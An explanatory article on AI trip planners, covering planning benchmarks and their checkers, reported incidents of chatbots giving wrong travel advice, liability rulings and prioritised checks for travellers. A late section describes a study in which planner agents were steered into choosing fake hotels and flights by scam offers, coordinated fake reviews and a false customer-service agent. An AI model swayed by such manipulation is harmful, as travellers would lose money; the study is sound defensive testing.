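Using a checker is fair if a real service could run the same check. A booking site has data on its prices and room capacities, so it can check a plan's total cost before showing the plan to a customer. It can't check rules that exist only in a benchmark, such as a researcher's list of the facilities a business traveller needs. A high score with the benchmark's checker therefore shows what a planner could do if the service had equally complete rules and data.

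Writing the code for such checks is fairly easy. In both studies by Gundawar and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo wrote many of TravelPlanner's checks, and they worked as well as the originals after minor corrections. But the researchers had told it what each check was for. Someone still has to think of a rule, such as the one about minimum stays, before a model can write a program to enforce it.

### Do language models need outside verifiers?

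Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that separate programs, rather than the language model, should verify whether a plan works. They consider models useful for suggesting plans, translating requests and helping to write checks. Both studies by Gundawar and colleagues put this idea into practice.

Some of the evidence supports using solvers and automatic checkers. When Zheng and colleagues asked models in 2024 to correct their own answers to the city puzzles, accuracy fell. Similarly, when Li and colleagues replaced a rule-based program for detecting contradictions with a language model in a film recommendation task, the success rate fell from 57% to 21%.

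Lee and colleagues agree that a checker is needed but argue that a solver is not. They say that translating a request into formal conditions takes considerable effort and expertise, and that writing a program to check whether a plan is good is often easier. Their results support this for TravelPlanner, where Mind Evolution did about as well as the solver. However, Mind Evolution may need to generate hundreds of plans to find a good one, and it can't prove that a request is impossible.

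Stronger models have since weakened the claim that language models can't plan. Gemini 3 Flash solved nearly all of a sample of the city puzzles with no outside help, while GPT-4o solved about 40% to 45% with a checker. On DeepPlanning, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61.5% of tasks unaided, while Qwen3.6-27B passed 33.8% with HyperMCTS. Developers may gain more from a better model than from a better search method.

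Checking is still useful despite these results. Opus 4.6 failed on nearly two plans in five, and its failed plans may look as convincing as the others. A traveller can't tell from a higher average score whether their own plan is good, but a program that adds up the cost and compares the dates can identify many of the bad ones.

As models improve, a checker also has to test fewer plans before it finds a correct one. If attempts were independent, a model that passes 4.4% of the time would need about 23 attempts on average to produce a correct plan, and one that passes 61.5% of the time would need fewer than two. Attempts at the same request tend to fail together, so both numbers are too low, but the difference would remain large.

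Stronger models also make better use of feedback. Hao and colleagues report that the LLM-Modulo loop reached 65% on TravelPlanner with o1-preview, compared with about 20% with GPT-4-Turbo. A verifier can reject every wrong answer, but the model still has to produce a right one. Kambhampati and colleagues reached only about 10% on a block-stacking puzzle with the usual names disguised, even with a verifier.

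## What has gone wrong for people who used AI to plan trips?

News organisations have described travellers who relied on AI and then missed flights, paid to reach places that do not exist, or needed rescue. Most of these accounts come from the travellers or from people who met them, and they often leave out exactly what the traveller asked the AI. They show what can go wrong but not how often, because news organisations rarely report on plans that work.

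### Places and events that did not exist

In September 2025, the BBC's *The perils of letting AI plan your next trip* reported that Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, who runs a trekking company in Peru, had met two tourists on their way to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" in the Andes. They showed him a screenshot that described the canyon in vivid detail, but it doesn't exist. Gongora Meza said the name combined two places that have nothing to do with the description. According to ZME Science's *Why trusting AI to plan your vacation could be a total disaster*, the pair had spent nearly $160 to reach a rural road without a guide.

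It is unclear which product wrote the description. The British consumer organisation Which? attributes it to ChatGPT in *AI can help plan a cheaper holiday*, but the guide mentions only a screenshot in the remarks quoted by ZME Science.

An invented attraction in Tasmania misled people who may never have used a chatbot. A blog post on the Tasmania Tours website recommended "Weldborough Hot Springs" as a peaceful forest retreat and a favourite among hikers. Ralphs (2026), in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, reported for CNN that Kristy Probert, who owns the local hotel, first heard from puzzled tourists in September 2025. She was soon taking about five calls a day, and two or three people a day arrived in person.

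The tour company's owner, Scott Hennessey, said that he had outsourced his marketing and that the post went online while he was abroad. He blamed "our AI", but Ralphs does not name the model. Euronews (2026) reported that the same article listed the Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs, which are real, so a reader who looked them up would have had more reason to trust the false entry.

A different error involves a real event that is not taking place. On the first weekend of September 2026, more than ten coaches of tourists arrived in Jurilovca, Romania, for a festival of *borș*, a sour soup, that the village had not organised that year. *Sute de oameni au ajuns în Jurilovca pentru un festival* (Tescan, 2026) reported that the mayor then asked ChatGPT about the festival himself, and it gave that weekend as the date.

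The mayor's test shows that ChatGPT gave a wrong answer, but it doesn't show that the coaches came because of that answer. Coach parties usually have an organiser, who may have relied on an old calendar. *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* (2026), from the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, attributes the incident directly to ChatGPT and other AI systems and puts the number of visitors in the thousands, but an AI system wrote that summary. Tescan's headline puts the number in the hundreds, which is more consistent with about ten coaches.

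### Entry rules that depend on the passport

In March 2025, Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, missed a conference because ChatGPT had wrongly answered that he did not need a visa for Chile. The OECD monitor lists the case as *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025).

In August 2025, airline staff refused to let the Spanish influencer Mery Caldass and her boyfriend board a flight to Puerto Rico, a US territory, where they were going to a concert. They didn't have an ESTA, the online authorisation that the United States requires from visitors who are exempt from a visa. Caldass said in a video that she had asked ChatGPT whether they needed a visa, and the answer was no. On her account that answer was literally true, because Spanish tourists do not normally need a visa for a short visit, although NDTV's *ChatGPT's Wrong Advice Leaves Influencer Couple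 Stranded At Airport* describes the advice as incorrect. But the couple needed to know whether they could board with only their passports, and an experienced travel agent would have told them about the ESTA even if they had asked only about a visa.

In the third case, a chatbot told Rita Santos, who is trying to visit every country, that she could get a visa at the border. When she reached a land crossing between Vietnam and Cambodia, officials would not issue one for her nationality. *iVisa warns travellers over AI visa advice after border snag* (Salivio, 2026) does not name the chatbot. The story comes from iVisa, which sells help with visa applications and so benefits if travellers distrust free advice.

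Rules of this kind depend on factors such as the traveller's nationality, the purpose of the visit and sometimes the border post, so an answer that is right for most people who ask can still be wrong for one of them. Smartraveller, the Australian Government's travel advice service, singles out visas and local laws as details to double-check because mistakes there can have serious consequences.

### The last ropeway and the incoming tide

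In 2025, Dana Yao and her husband used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike up Mount Misen in Japan. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1635* (2026), which lists the BBC's report among its sources, ChatGPT told them the last ropeway down left at 5:30 p.m. When the couple reached the summit, the ropeway had already closed, and they were stranded.

The error resembles the closing-time failures in the benchmarks, but it was more serious than losing an afternoon to a closed museum because these two were on top of a mountain near nightfall. Even when the timetable is right, a plan that depends on the last departure of the day leaves no room for a slow climb.

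At about the same time, two swimmers got into trouble at Sully Island in South Wales, which people can reach on foot at low tide. One of them said ChatGPT had given low tide as 9:30 a.m. and that conditions were completely different when they started back. A restaurant owner on the shore, Gordon Hadfield, saw them and used a megaphone to make them turn round. Tangermann notes in *Two People Almost Drown After Asking ChatGPT When Low Tide Was* that the tide can cross the causeway at up to eight miles per hour. A spokesperson for the lifeboat service said the warnings from Hadfield and the volunteers had almost certainly saved lives.

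Rescue teams have also gone out for hikers whose plans did not suit them. Tangermann also recounts that in spring 2025, two people near Vancouver ran into snow at altitude in flat-soled trainers, reportedly after following ChatGPT's advice. On August 31, 2026, rescuers helped three hikers stranded near the Clear Creek route on Mount Shasta in California. The sheriff's office called the use of AI to plan the trip a "critical misstep", ABC News reported in *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026). Williams (2026) says in *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued* that the hikers were novices and had used Google's Gemini.

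Novices needed rescue from mountains before chatbots existed, so inexperience is probably part of the explanation. *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) describes chatbots as the latest of several new technologies to lead to wilderness rescues. A beginner can also choose the wrong mountain from a guidebook, but a chatbot, unlike a guidebook, can ask about experience, equipment and fitness before it recommends a route.

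### What surveys and tests add

The most specific survey figures on how many travellers run into such errors come from Greetwell, a travel concierge company that gains customers if people lose confidence in AI planning. KVIA's *Survey* (2026), a syndicated article published in September, reports that 55% of travellers who had used AI received at least one bad recommendation.

| Problem (respondents could choose several) | Share of AI-using travellers |
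|---|---|
| Wrong price, opening hours or other detail | 27% |
| Fully booked or unavailable | 21% |
| Not what they had asked for | 17% |
| Place, tour or activity that did not exist | 16% |
| Business that had closed permanently | 10% |

The two most common complaints in the survey were about real places, where the AI's details were wrong or there was no room. The survey's headline was that AI had invented a destination for one user in six. Affected travellers reported an average of between one and two types of problem each, so many had more than one.

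One in six is the share of travellers who reported a bad recommendation, and the share of recommendations that were bad could be far smaller. If each traveller had planned three trips and received ten recommendations for each, and errors were independent, an invention rate of only 0.6% per recommendation would be enough for 16% of travellers to receive at least one invented recommendation. The survey also depends on what people noticed, since someone who neither checked a suggested restaurant nor went to it could not report that it didn't exist.

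More users in the same survey said their trust in AI had grown over the past year (34%) than said it had fallen (14%), but those who had had a problem were more than four times as likely to report a fall.

Estimates of how many people plan trips with AI vary widely. Greetwell found that 53% of its respondents had used or tried it. In 2026 figures quoted in the same article, the consulting firm Deloitte found that use for travel had risen from 15% to 25% in a year. Anne Hardy, an adjunct professor of tourism at Southern Cross University in Australia, gave CNN a figure of about 37%. The questions probably differed, and having once tried a chatbot is a much looser standard than using one for this year's holiday.

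Hardy also said that, according to tourism research, 90% of AI-generated itineraries contain mistakes. She did not name the research in Ralphs's report, so it is hard to know which models it covered or what counted as a mistake. The rate could be this high even if most details were correct. If each detail had an independent 11% chance of being wrong, an itinerary with 20 details would have a 90% chance of containing at least one error. Some of those errors might be minor, such as a museum ticket that costs slightly more than stated.

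Tests of finished itineraries are more informative because someone checks every item, including those with errors a traveller might not notice. In one test of ChatGPT, 52% of the itineraries included a visit outside opening hours, and about a quarter involved backtracking or needless detours. Travel News' *AI-generated itineraries lead travellers astray* reports that ChatGPT suggested breakfast at 08:00 in a Tokyo café that opens at noon, and invented a restaurant in Rome. ChatGPT also allowed two hours for the Changing of the Guard in London, which takes 45 minutes, but only two and a half hours for a zoo, a national museum and a shrine in Tokyo.

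The article says the Pergamon Museum in Berlin, another of ChatGPT's suggestions, is closed until 2026, so the test took place before then. Current models with web search would probably avoid some of these errors. But in the benchmarks, too, problems with time and order were more common than invented places.

InsureMyTrip, which sells travel insurance, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and other models to plan a week of luxury travel in Switzerland for four adults, two of them over 60. Thairath, a Thai news outlet, reports that the itinerary looked polished and reasonable but contained many small and large errors. The company has an interest in making travel look risky, and a single request cannot establish an error rate, but the result suggests that a quick read is a poor way to find such errors.

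Which? found that AI tools repeated a tabloid myth that Spain had banned British tourists. It tells its readers to write more detailed prompts and still double-check the answers, but a better prompt would do little to prevent this error because the false claim was already in circulation.

### Which errors live data can remove

The main travel sites added AI chatbots in 2023. Booking.com's chief executive, Glenn Fogel, warned that such systems had "a terrible habit of hallucinating" (Axios, *AI isn't 100% ready for trip-planning just yet*, 2023). The largest change since then is that general chatbots can look up current information.

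Chatbots get current travel information mainly by searching ordinary web pages or by connecting to a travel company's system, which supplies structured records of prices and availability. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that users could open Booking.com and Expedia inside ChatGPT, see current offers and complete the purchase with the travel company. The following month, Google announced a trip-planning tool for AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine. The tool combines current flight and hotel prices with information from Google Maps and the web. OpenAI also displays a notice in ChatGPT that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

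Connecting an AI planner to a booking system should remove most errors about whether a hotel exists, what it costs tonight and whether it has a room. These include the two most common complaints in Greetwell's survey, at least for things people can book. But the incidents above concerned a canyon, a spring, a village festival, entry rules, a ropeway, a tide and mountain routes, most of which no travel agency sells. None of them began with an invented flight or hotel.

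| Error | Information that would correct it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented canyon | A reliable map or place database | The chatbot substitutes a real place that does not match the description |
| Invented hot springs | The same, from an independent source | A web search finds the false blog post |
| Festival not held this year | A notice from the organiser | Nobody posts a notice, and last year's page is still online |
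| Missing travel authorisation | Official entry rules | The chatbot does not ask about nationality, or answers only the literal question |
| Wrong last ropeway | The operator's timetable for that date | The walk takes longer than planned |
| Wrong low tide | A tide table for that place and date | The traveller misjudges how long the crossing stays safe |
| Unsuitable mountain route | Current snow and weather reports | The chatbot does not know how experienced the hikers are |

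Tide times don't require live data, because authorities calculate tide tables long in advance and shops still sell them on paper. ChatGPT only had to find the right table, or decline to give a time without one.

The main weakness of web search is that a chatbot can find and cite a page that is wrong. While the blog post about the hot springs was online, a chatbot searching for hot springs in Tasmania could have found it on a genuine tour company's website and cited it. Smartraveller advises people to ask an AI tool for its sources and booking links. That is useful if they open the sources and consider who wrote them, but a link alone would have made the springs look more credible.

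Access to current data also doesn't ensure that the parts of a plan fit together. A booking system can confirm a room in one city and a train from another even if the traveller can't reach the station in time. Of Greetwell's respondents, 14% had used AI both to research and to book a trip, while 34% had used it for research alone. Those who used it only for research may not discover a mistake until they try to book, or until they arrive if the mistake involves a hike or a free attraction.

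### Who is responsible for wrong advice

The best-known ruling concerns the chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt asked it about bereavement fares, the reduced prices for people who travel because a relative has died. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought tickets, travelled and applied for the reduced rate, but Air Canada refused.

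In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for the customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given Moffatt false information and he had lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal answered that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

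Air Canada lost even though its chatbot had linked to the correct policy, so a company can't safely assume that such a link protects it from liability for its assistant's wrong answer. But the decision does not bind other courts, and it rested on facts missing from most of the cases above: Air Canada sold the tickets, wrote the policy and offered the chatbot as a way to learn about it.

Tasmania Tours' position is closer to Air Canada's, because it published the false recommendation on its own website to attract business. Outsourcing the text would not necessarily protect a company, since Australian law prohibits misleading conduct in trade even when it is unintentional. A disappointed visitor would still have to show that the post caused a loss, and the loss from a drive to Weldborough may be too small to justify a lawsuit. The company told CNN that it had suffered online abuse and damage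 to its reputation.

A claim against the maker of a general chatbot would be harder. OpenAI did not sell Pollard his flight or set Chile's entry rules, and it warns users to check important answers. Pollard would have to persuade a court that the company owed him a duty of care and that he reasonably relied on the chatbot without checking an official website. Caldass would face a further difficulty if ChatGPT correctly answered the question she asked. She could argue that leaving out the ESTA made the answer misleading, but much would depend on the wording of the conversation.

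Products that combine a general chatbot with a travel company's listings fall between these cases. If the travel company supplies a wrong price, the reasoning in *Moffatt* suggests that company would be liable. If the chatbot misstates a correct price in its summary, the traveller might have to decide which company to claim against, and would need a record of what each had displayed.

Different rules may eventually apply to physical injury. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers death, injury and damage to property, but not purely financial losses such as a missed flight. It also does not count information itself as a product, so it is uncertain whether a wrong tide time from a chatbot would be a software defect.

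## How far do benchmark scores predict a usable trip?

A benchmark score predicts real trips well only if the test's data and rules resemble what travellers encounter. There is little direct evidence that scores do predict real trips. Trip.com's trial on its own website measured whether users accepted an itinerary, not whether the trip then worked. *WorldTravel* claims that its scores correlate with performance in real use, on the grounds that its screenshots resemble the pages of real booking sites. Judging how well scores predict real trips therefore depends mostly on examining how the tests are designed, because each design choice raises or lowers scores.

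### Records that match no real place

Xie and colleagues gave TravelPlanner's restaurants random cuisines as well as random cities, according to an appendix. Their sample trip to Charlotte includes Birbal Ji Dhaba and Nagaland's Kitchen. The names suggest Indian food, but the database could list either restaurant as Mexican or French. House rules for the accommodation, such as a ban on pets, are random too. The attractions come from Google's map data and the flight times from 2022 records, so one itinerary can combine a real museum, a 2022 flight and a restaurant that is probably somewhere else.

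Some prices also look wrong. Under the formula in the appendix, a taxi costs about a seventh as much as driving the same distance yourself, unless the two figures are swapped.

The check for invented places errs in both directions. It fails a plan that recommends a real Charlotte café missing from the database, which makes the invention rate too high, and it passes a plan that copies a false record from the database, which makes the rate too low. Agents that follow their instructions take names only from the search tools, so the second error is probably more common. A perfect score on TravelPlanner means that the agent used its data faithfully, but a traveller still couldn't take the trip.

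Xie and colleagues defend the closed database by saying that it gives every agent the same unchanging information. Qi and colleagues argue that only a controlled database lets them prove that a perfect plan exists, and that republishing real listings would raise copyright and privacy problems. These are good reasons to trust a comparison between two agents on the same test, but weaker reasons to expect the same score in a real city.

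Qi and colleagues also conclude that any shortfall from a perfect score is due to the agent rather than the marking. Their reference answers prove that each task has a perfect answer, but a plan that fails might still work for a traveller, since TREK also rejects plans that lack the facilities on its fixed list for each type of traveller, whether or not an actual traveller would miss them.

VeriTrip uses fixed copies of real web pages. Xu and colleagues collected hotel data from September 2025 and flight data from October and November. They took the correct answers from the same pages so that later changes could not make a request unsolvable. An agent that used the current timetable instead would lose marks.

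### Marking that is stricter or looser than a traveller

TravelPlanner and DeepPlanning both use a language model to convert the itinerary for marking, and that model can add its own errors. DeepPlanning's sample trip to Nanjing has 28 timed lines. If the model garbled lines at random at a hypothetical rate of one in 200, it would damage about 13% of plans of that length. Most of these errors would lower the score, but correcting a misspelt hotel name would raise it. Zhang and colleagues limit the problem by prescribing a strict format for every line, and they use code for the marking itself to make it accurate and consistent.

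DeepPlanning's instructions require names exactly as the search tools return them, so an agent must write "Temple of Heaven Park" and not "Temple of Heaven". Zhang and colleagues explain that a changed name breaks later lookups. VeriTrip avoids this problem by accepting names that are similar enough, but it could therefore accept the wrong branch of a restaurant chain.

Such rules are easy to break, even in the researchers' own examples. The Nanjing plan goes straight from the Laomendong quarter to dinner at a teahouse, although the instructions require a journey between any two places. If the two are close together, a traveller would hardly notice the omission.

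The example in TravelPlanner's prompt pairs a request with a plan that doesn't match it. The request is for seven people to travel from Roanoke to Illinois for a week without flying, but the plan is a three-day trip from Ithaca to Charlotte by plane. The plan also uses the Olive Tree Cafe twice, which breaks the benchmark's rule against repeating restaurants. The example is there to show the format, but a model that imitated its content would lose marks. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people define common sense differently, and they invite discussion of their rules.

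VeriTrip's budget check, by contrast, is too lenient. In the example that Xu and colleagues give, a trip with a $2,000 limit passes at up to $3,000, and the total covers transport, hotels and tickets but not meals. Some leeway is realistic, but most people would not accept 50%. A plan that passes this check could fail DeepPlanning's by a wide margin, so the two benchmarks' budget results are not comparable.

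### Trips with few right answers

A city break can usually be planned in many acceptable ways, but DeepPlanning and WorldTravel remove most of them by design. Scores are therefore lower than they would be for an ordinary trip, where a visitor who finds the cathedral full at 18:30 can go the next morning or see something else.

The designers reply that looser tests let an agent solve each part of the trip separately, so a poor choice in one part may not affect the rest. Having a single solution also makes the answer easier to verify. Tests this strict are a sound way to check whether an agent can coordinate several bookings, but their scores measure performance on unusually tight days, on which the human testers also failed more than a fifth of the time.

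Other design choices make the tasks easier than real requests. Xu and colleagues discarded requests that could not be answered from their web pages, and used an agent running GPT-4.5 to find and remove others that seemed unsolvable. But real travellers ask about places with little reliable information online. *WorldTravel* leaves out random delays so that a program can check whether a timetable works. A plan with exactly 15 minutes between two bookings can pass, even though one late bus would make the traveller late for the second.

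### Newer models and limits on searching

Published scores go out of date quickly. The best result on DeepPlanning's travel tasks rose from 35.0% in January 2026 to 61.5% by March. VeriTrip appeared in May 2026 with results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Outdated scores make current systems look worse than they are. The designers release their code and data so that others can test newer models.

That remedy creates the opposite risk, because developers can train models on public tasks or similar ones. Such training raised small models' scores well above GPT-5's on TravelPlanner, although the models remained much weaker in general. Xie and colleagues encourage developers to use TravelPlanner's training set but prohibit cheating on its validation and test sets. Xu and colleagues concede that some of VeriTrip's pages may already be in models' training data, but argue that unclear photographs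 and strict fact checks limit the advantage.

People may also use a different version of a model from the one tested. GPT-5.2 passed almost none of DeepPlanning's travel tasks with reasoning switched off, so a consumer product that limits reasoning to save money could do much worse than the headline score.

Limits on searching can also lower scores. In TravelPlanner, the reference for a seven-day trip has 17 searches, counting both flights and driving for each journey. An agent must also save each result in a separate action, look up the cities in the state and then call the planning step. That makes 36 actions, but the limit was 30. An agent that checked only one form of transport for each journey would need 28, just within the limit.

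This limit probably made little difference to GPT-4-Turbo, because it saved an average of only 9.3 results on those trips. The limit of 30 calls in *WorldTravel* probably made little difference either, since GPT-5.2 did no better on the hardest tasks when the prompt supplied every fact. DeepPlanning's limit of 400 calls left even GPT-5.2 plenty of room. Qi and colleagues have a different reason to limit searches, because they think a benchmark should also measure how efficiently a model uses tools.

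### What changes when the trip is real

Real planning is easier in some ways. If the visitors to Nanjing had a limit of 2,900 yuan, most would probably accept a plan that cost 2,923. A traveller can also read a draft, notice that it has too many museums and ask for another. DeepPlanning's agents must not ask questions and get only one attempt, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. They also warn that their artificial requests may differ from real ones. Judging by Trip.com's logs, real requests usually have fewer conditions.

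Travellers can fix a plan's errors before they leave only if they notice them. A missing lunch is easy to spot, but a real train number with the wrong departure time looks correct until someone checks it. Travellers can also recover from some errors during the trip. If a restaurant has closed, they can eat next door, whereas a benchmark fails the whole plan.

Real trips are also harder because a plan can go out of date before the traveller books it. In a sandbox, a room that is available when the agent searches stays available, but on a live site the price may rise or the last room may go while the traveller is reading the plan. One change can force others. For example, a later flight may require another hotel night and a different museum slot. Xu and colleagues warn against extending their results to live booking, where prices change and tickets sell out, because it requires abilities that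 VeriTrip does not test.

Old and false web pages are another difficulty. When Xu and colleagues included misleading pages about attractions, all three models compared delivered fewer plans and passed fewer checks than with neutral pages. The researchers suggest that agents should look for contradictions between sources before planning. This would help when two pages give different opening hours, but not when no other source contradicts a false page.

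### Fake offers and fake reviews

Most benchmarks use a sandbox in which every record counts as true, so they cannot show what happens when a seller lies. Gao and Wu's 2026 survey lists one study that tested this. In *Is Your LLM-Based Multi-Agent a Reliable Real-World Planner?*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a travel planner from several agents that searched real hotel and flight sites. The researchers then added fraud at two stages.

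In the first test, GPT-4o played a scammer who mixed four fake offers with four real ones, and the model under test ranked all eight. In the second, the model had already chosen a real hotel or flight when fake customers criticised that choice and praised a fake alternative. In the third, a fake customer service agent tried to change the model's choice over four rounds, moving from vague suggestions to claims of scarcity and appeals for sympathy.

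The table shows how often both the hotel and the flight in the final plan were real.

| Model | Fake offers in the list | One fake reviewer | Four fake reviewers | False customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.2% | 82.5% | 4.0% | 73.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.7% | 98.0% | 27.6% | 35.4% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 18.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 40.7% |

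The table leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro because its published score for fake offers is higher than its score for flights alone, which is impossible.

With four real offers in each list of eight, random choice would produce a real hotel and a real flight 25% of the time. GPT-4o chose both correctly only 7.0% of the time, so it favored the fakes. Yao and colleagues explain that the fake offers had very low prices, near-perfect ratings and luxury extras, which planners normally look for. A separate open-source planner, whose instructions stressed low costs, ranked a real hotel first only 13.5% of the time. Telling an agent to find the best deal may therefore make it easier to cheat.

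Repeated criticism also swayed the agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always kept its real bookings when one fake reviewer criticised them, but usually gave up at least one booking when four did. The agents seem to have treated agreement between strangers as evidence. However, an agent that ignored every review would score 100%, so this measure cannot show whether a model can tell a false complaint from an honest one.

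Yao and colleagues then had GPT-4o label each piece of information as reliable or not before the planner used it. This helped most of the weaker models considerably but often worsened Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results, probably because GPT-4o was itself easy to fool.

The models are all from early 2025 or before, and current ones may resist fraud much better. Every test case also included fraud, so the results do not show how often real users would lose money. But the researchers deliberately made the offers look suspicious to a person, with implausible prices or unsafe payment methods, so more careful fraud might have worked better. A booking assistant could avoid much of the danger by paying only sellers that the company has already verified, regardless of reviews.

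### From a failed plan to a ruined trip

A hypothetical example shows why a failed plan and a ruined trip are different things. Suppose an itinerary has 30 items, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is

$$
1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26
$$

or 26%, so the whole-plan pass rate would be 74%. Now suppose that only four items are both costly and irreversible: the outbound flight, the return flight, a non-refundable hotel and an entry permit. The chance of an error in at least one of those is

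$$
1 - 0.99^{4} \approx 0.039
$$

or 3.9%. Only about 15% of the failed plans would contain a costly error. The rest would have problems such as a wrong ticket price or a café that opens later than stated.

The pass rate still matters because the chance of an error that ruins the trip can't be higher than the chance of any error. If the checks cover everything that could ruin the trip, a 74% pass rate means that risk is at most 26%. Claude Opus 4.6's 61.5% on DeepPlanning would mean a risk of up to 38.5% on similar trips, which is too high to be reassuring. These limits don't hold if the checks miss something important. For example, none of DeepPlanning's 21 commonsense checks covers entry documents, and document problems caused several of the reported travel failures.

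Two planners with the same pass rate can also differ greatly in how often they make costly errors. Suppose a second planner gets each of the four costly items wrong 5% of the time and each of the other 26 items wrong only 0.37% of the time. Its pass rate is also 74%, but its chance of a costly error is 18.5%, nearly five times the first planner's. This concern is realistic because Xu and colleagues found that transport numbers and exact departure times were among the details agents most often got wrong. Benchmarks would be more useful to travellers if they reported errors in expensive bookings separately.

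### What to check first

A traveller with limited time should start with the checks that prevent the most loss per minute. One way to rank them is

$$
\text{Priority} = \frac{p \times L \times d}{t}
$$

where *p* is the chance that the item is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, *d* is the chance that the check reveals the error, and *t* is the time the check takes. If a wrong flight date has a probability of 1% and would cost €600, the expected loss is €6. If a café has a 10% chance of being closed and the inconvenience is worth €10, the expected loss is €1. When both checks take equally long and work equally well, the flight comes first, although the café is ten times as likely to be wrong.

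In the 30-item example, suppose the traveller checks only the four costly items and catches 90% of their errors. The chance of a costly error falls from 3.9% to 0.4%, but the chance of any error, which would make the whole plan fail, falls only from 26% to 23%.

Real errors are not independent, which changes the order slightly. If the agent has used the wrong month, both flights and the hotel will be wrong, so checking the dates protects several bookings at once. Physical danger also comes before money. The order suggested below is based on this reasoning and the reported incidents, not on a trial.

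| Order | What to check | Why it comes here | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tides, mountain conditions and the last transport back | An error could injure or strand someone | Tide tables, weather services and transport operators |
| 2 | Entry rules for each traveller's passport | An error can cancel the whole trip | Official government pages |
| 3 | Dates, number of travellers, cities and airports | One mistake can spoil several bookings | The original request, compared with every booking |
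| 4 | Non-refundable transport and lodging, and the time between connections | The money may be impossible to recover | The operator's or hotel's own site, just before payment |
| 5 | Tickets with a fixed entry time | A sold-out slot can disrupt the rest of the day | The venue's booking page |
| 6 | Restaurants and free sights | Replacements are usually easy to find | A current map, on the day |

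Cancellable bookings are less urgent to check because they reduce the loss from an error. A traveller who is unsure about a plan could pay slightly more for a refundable room and check it later.

A booking product can do much of this automatically. Just before payment, it can recheck the price, date and number of seats and stop the purchase if any of them has changed. It can ask for each traveller's nationality before answering questions about visas. It can also mark details it can't confirm, such as a small café's opening hours, as unchecked instead of presenting them as confidently as the flight.
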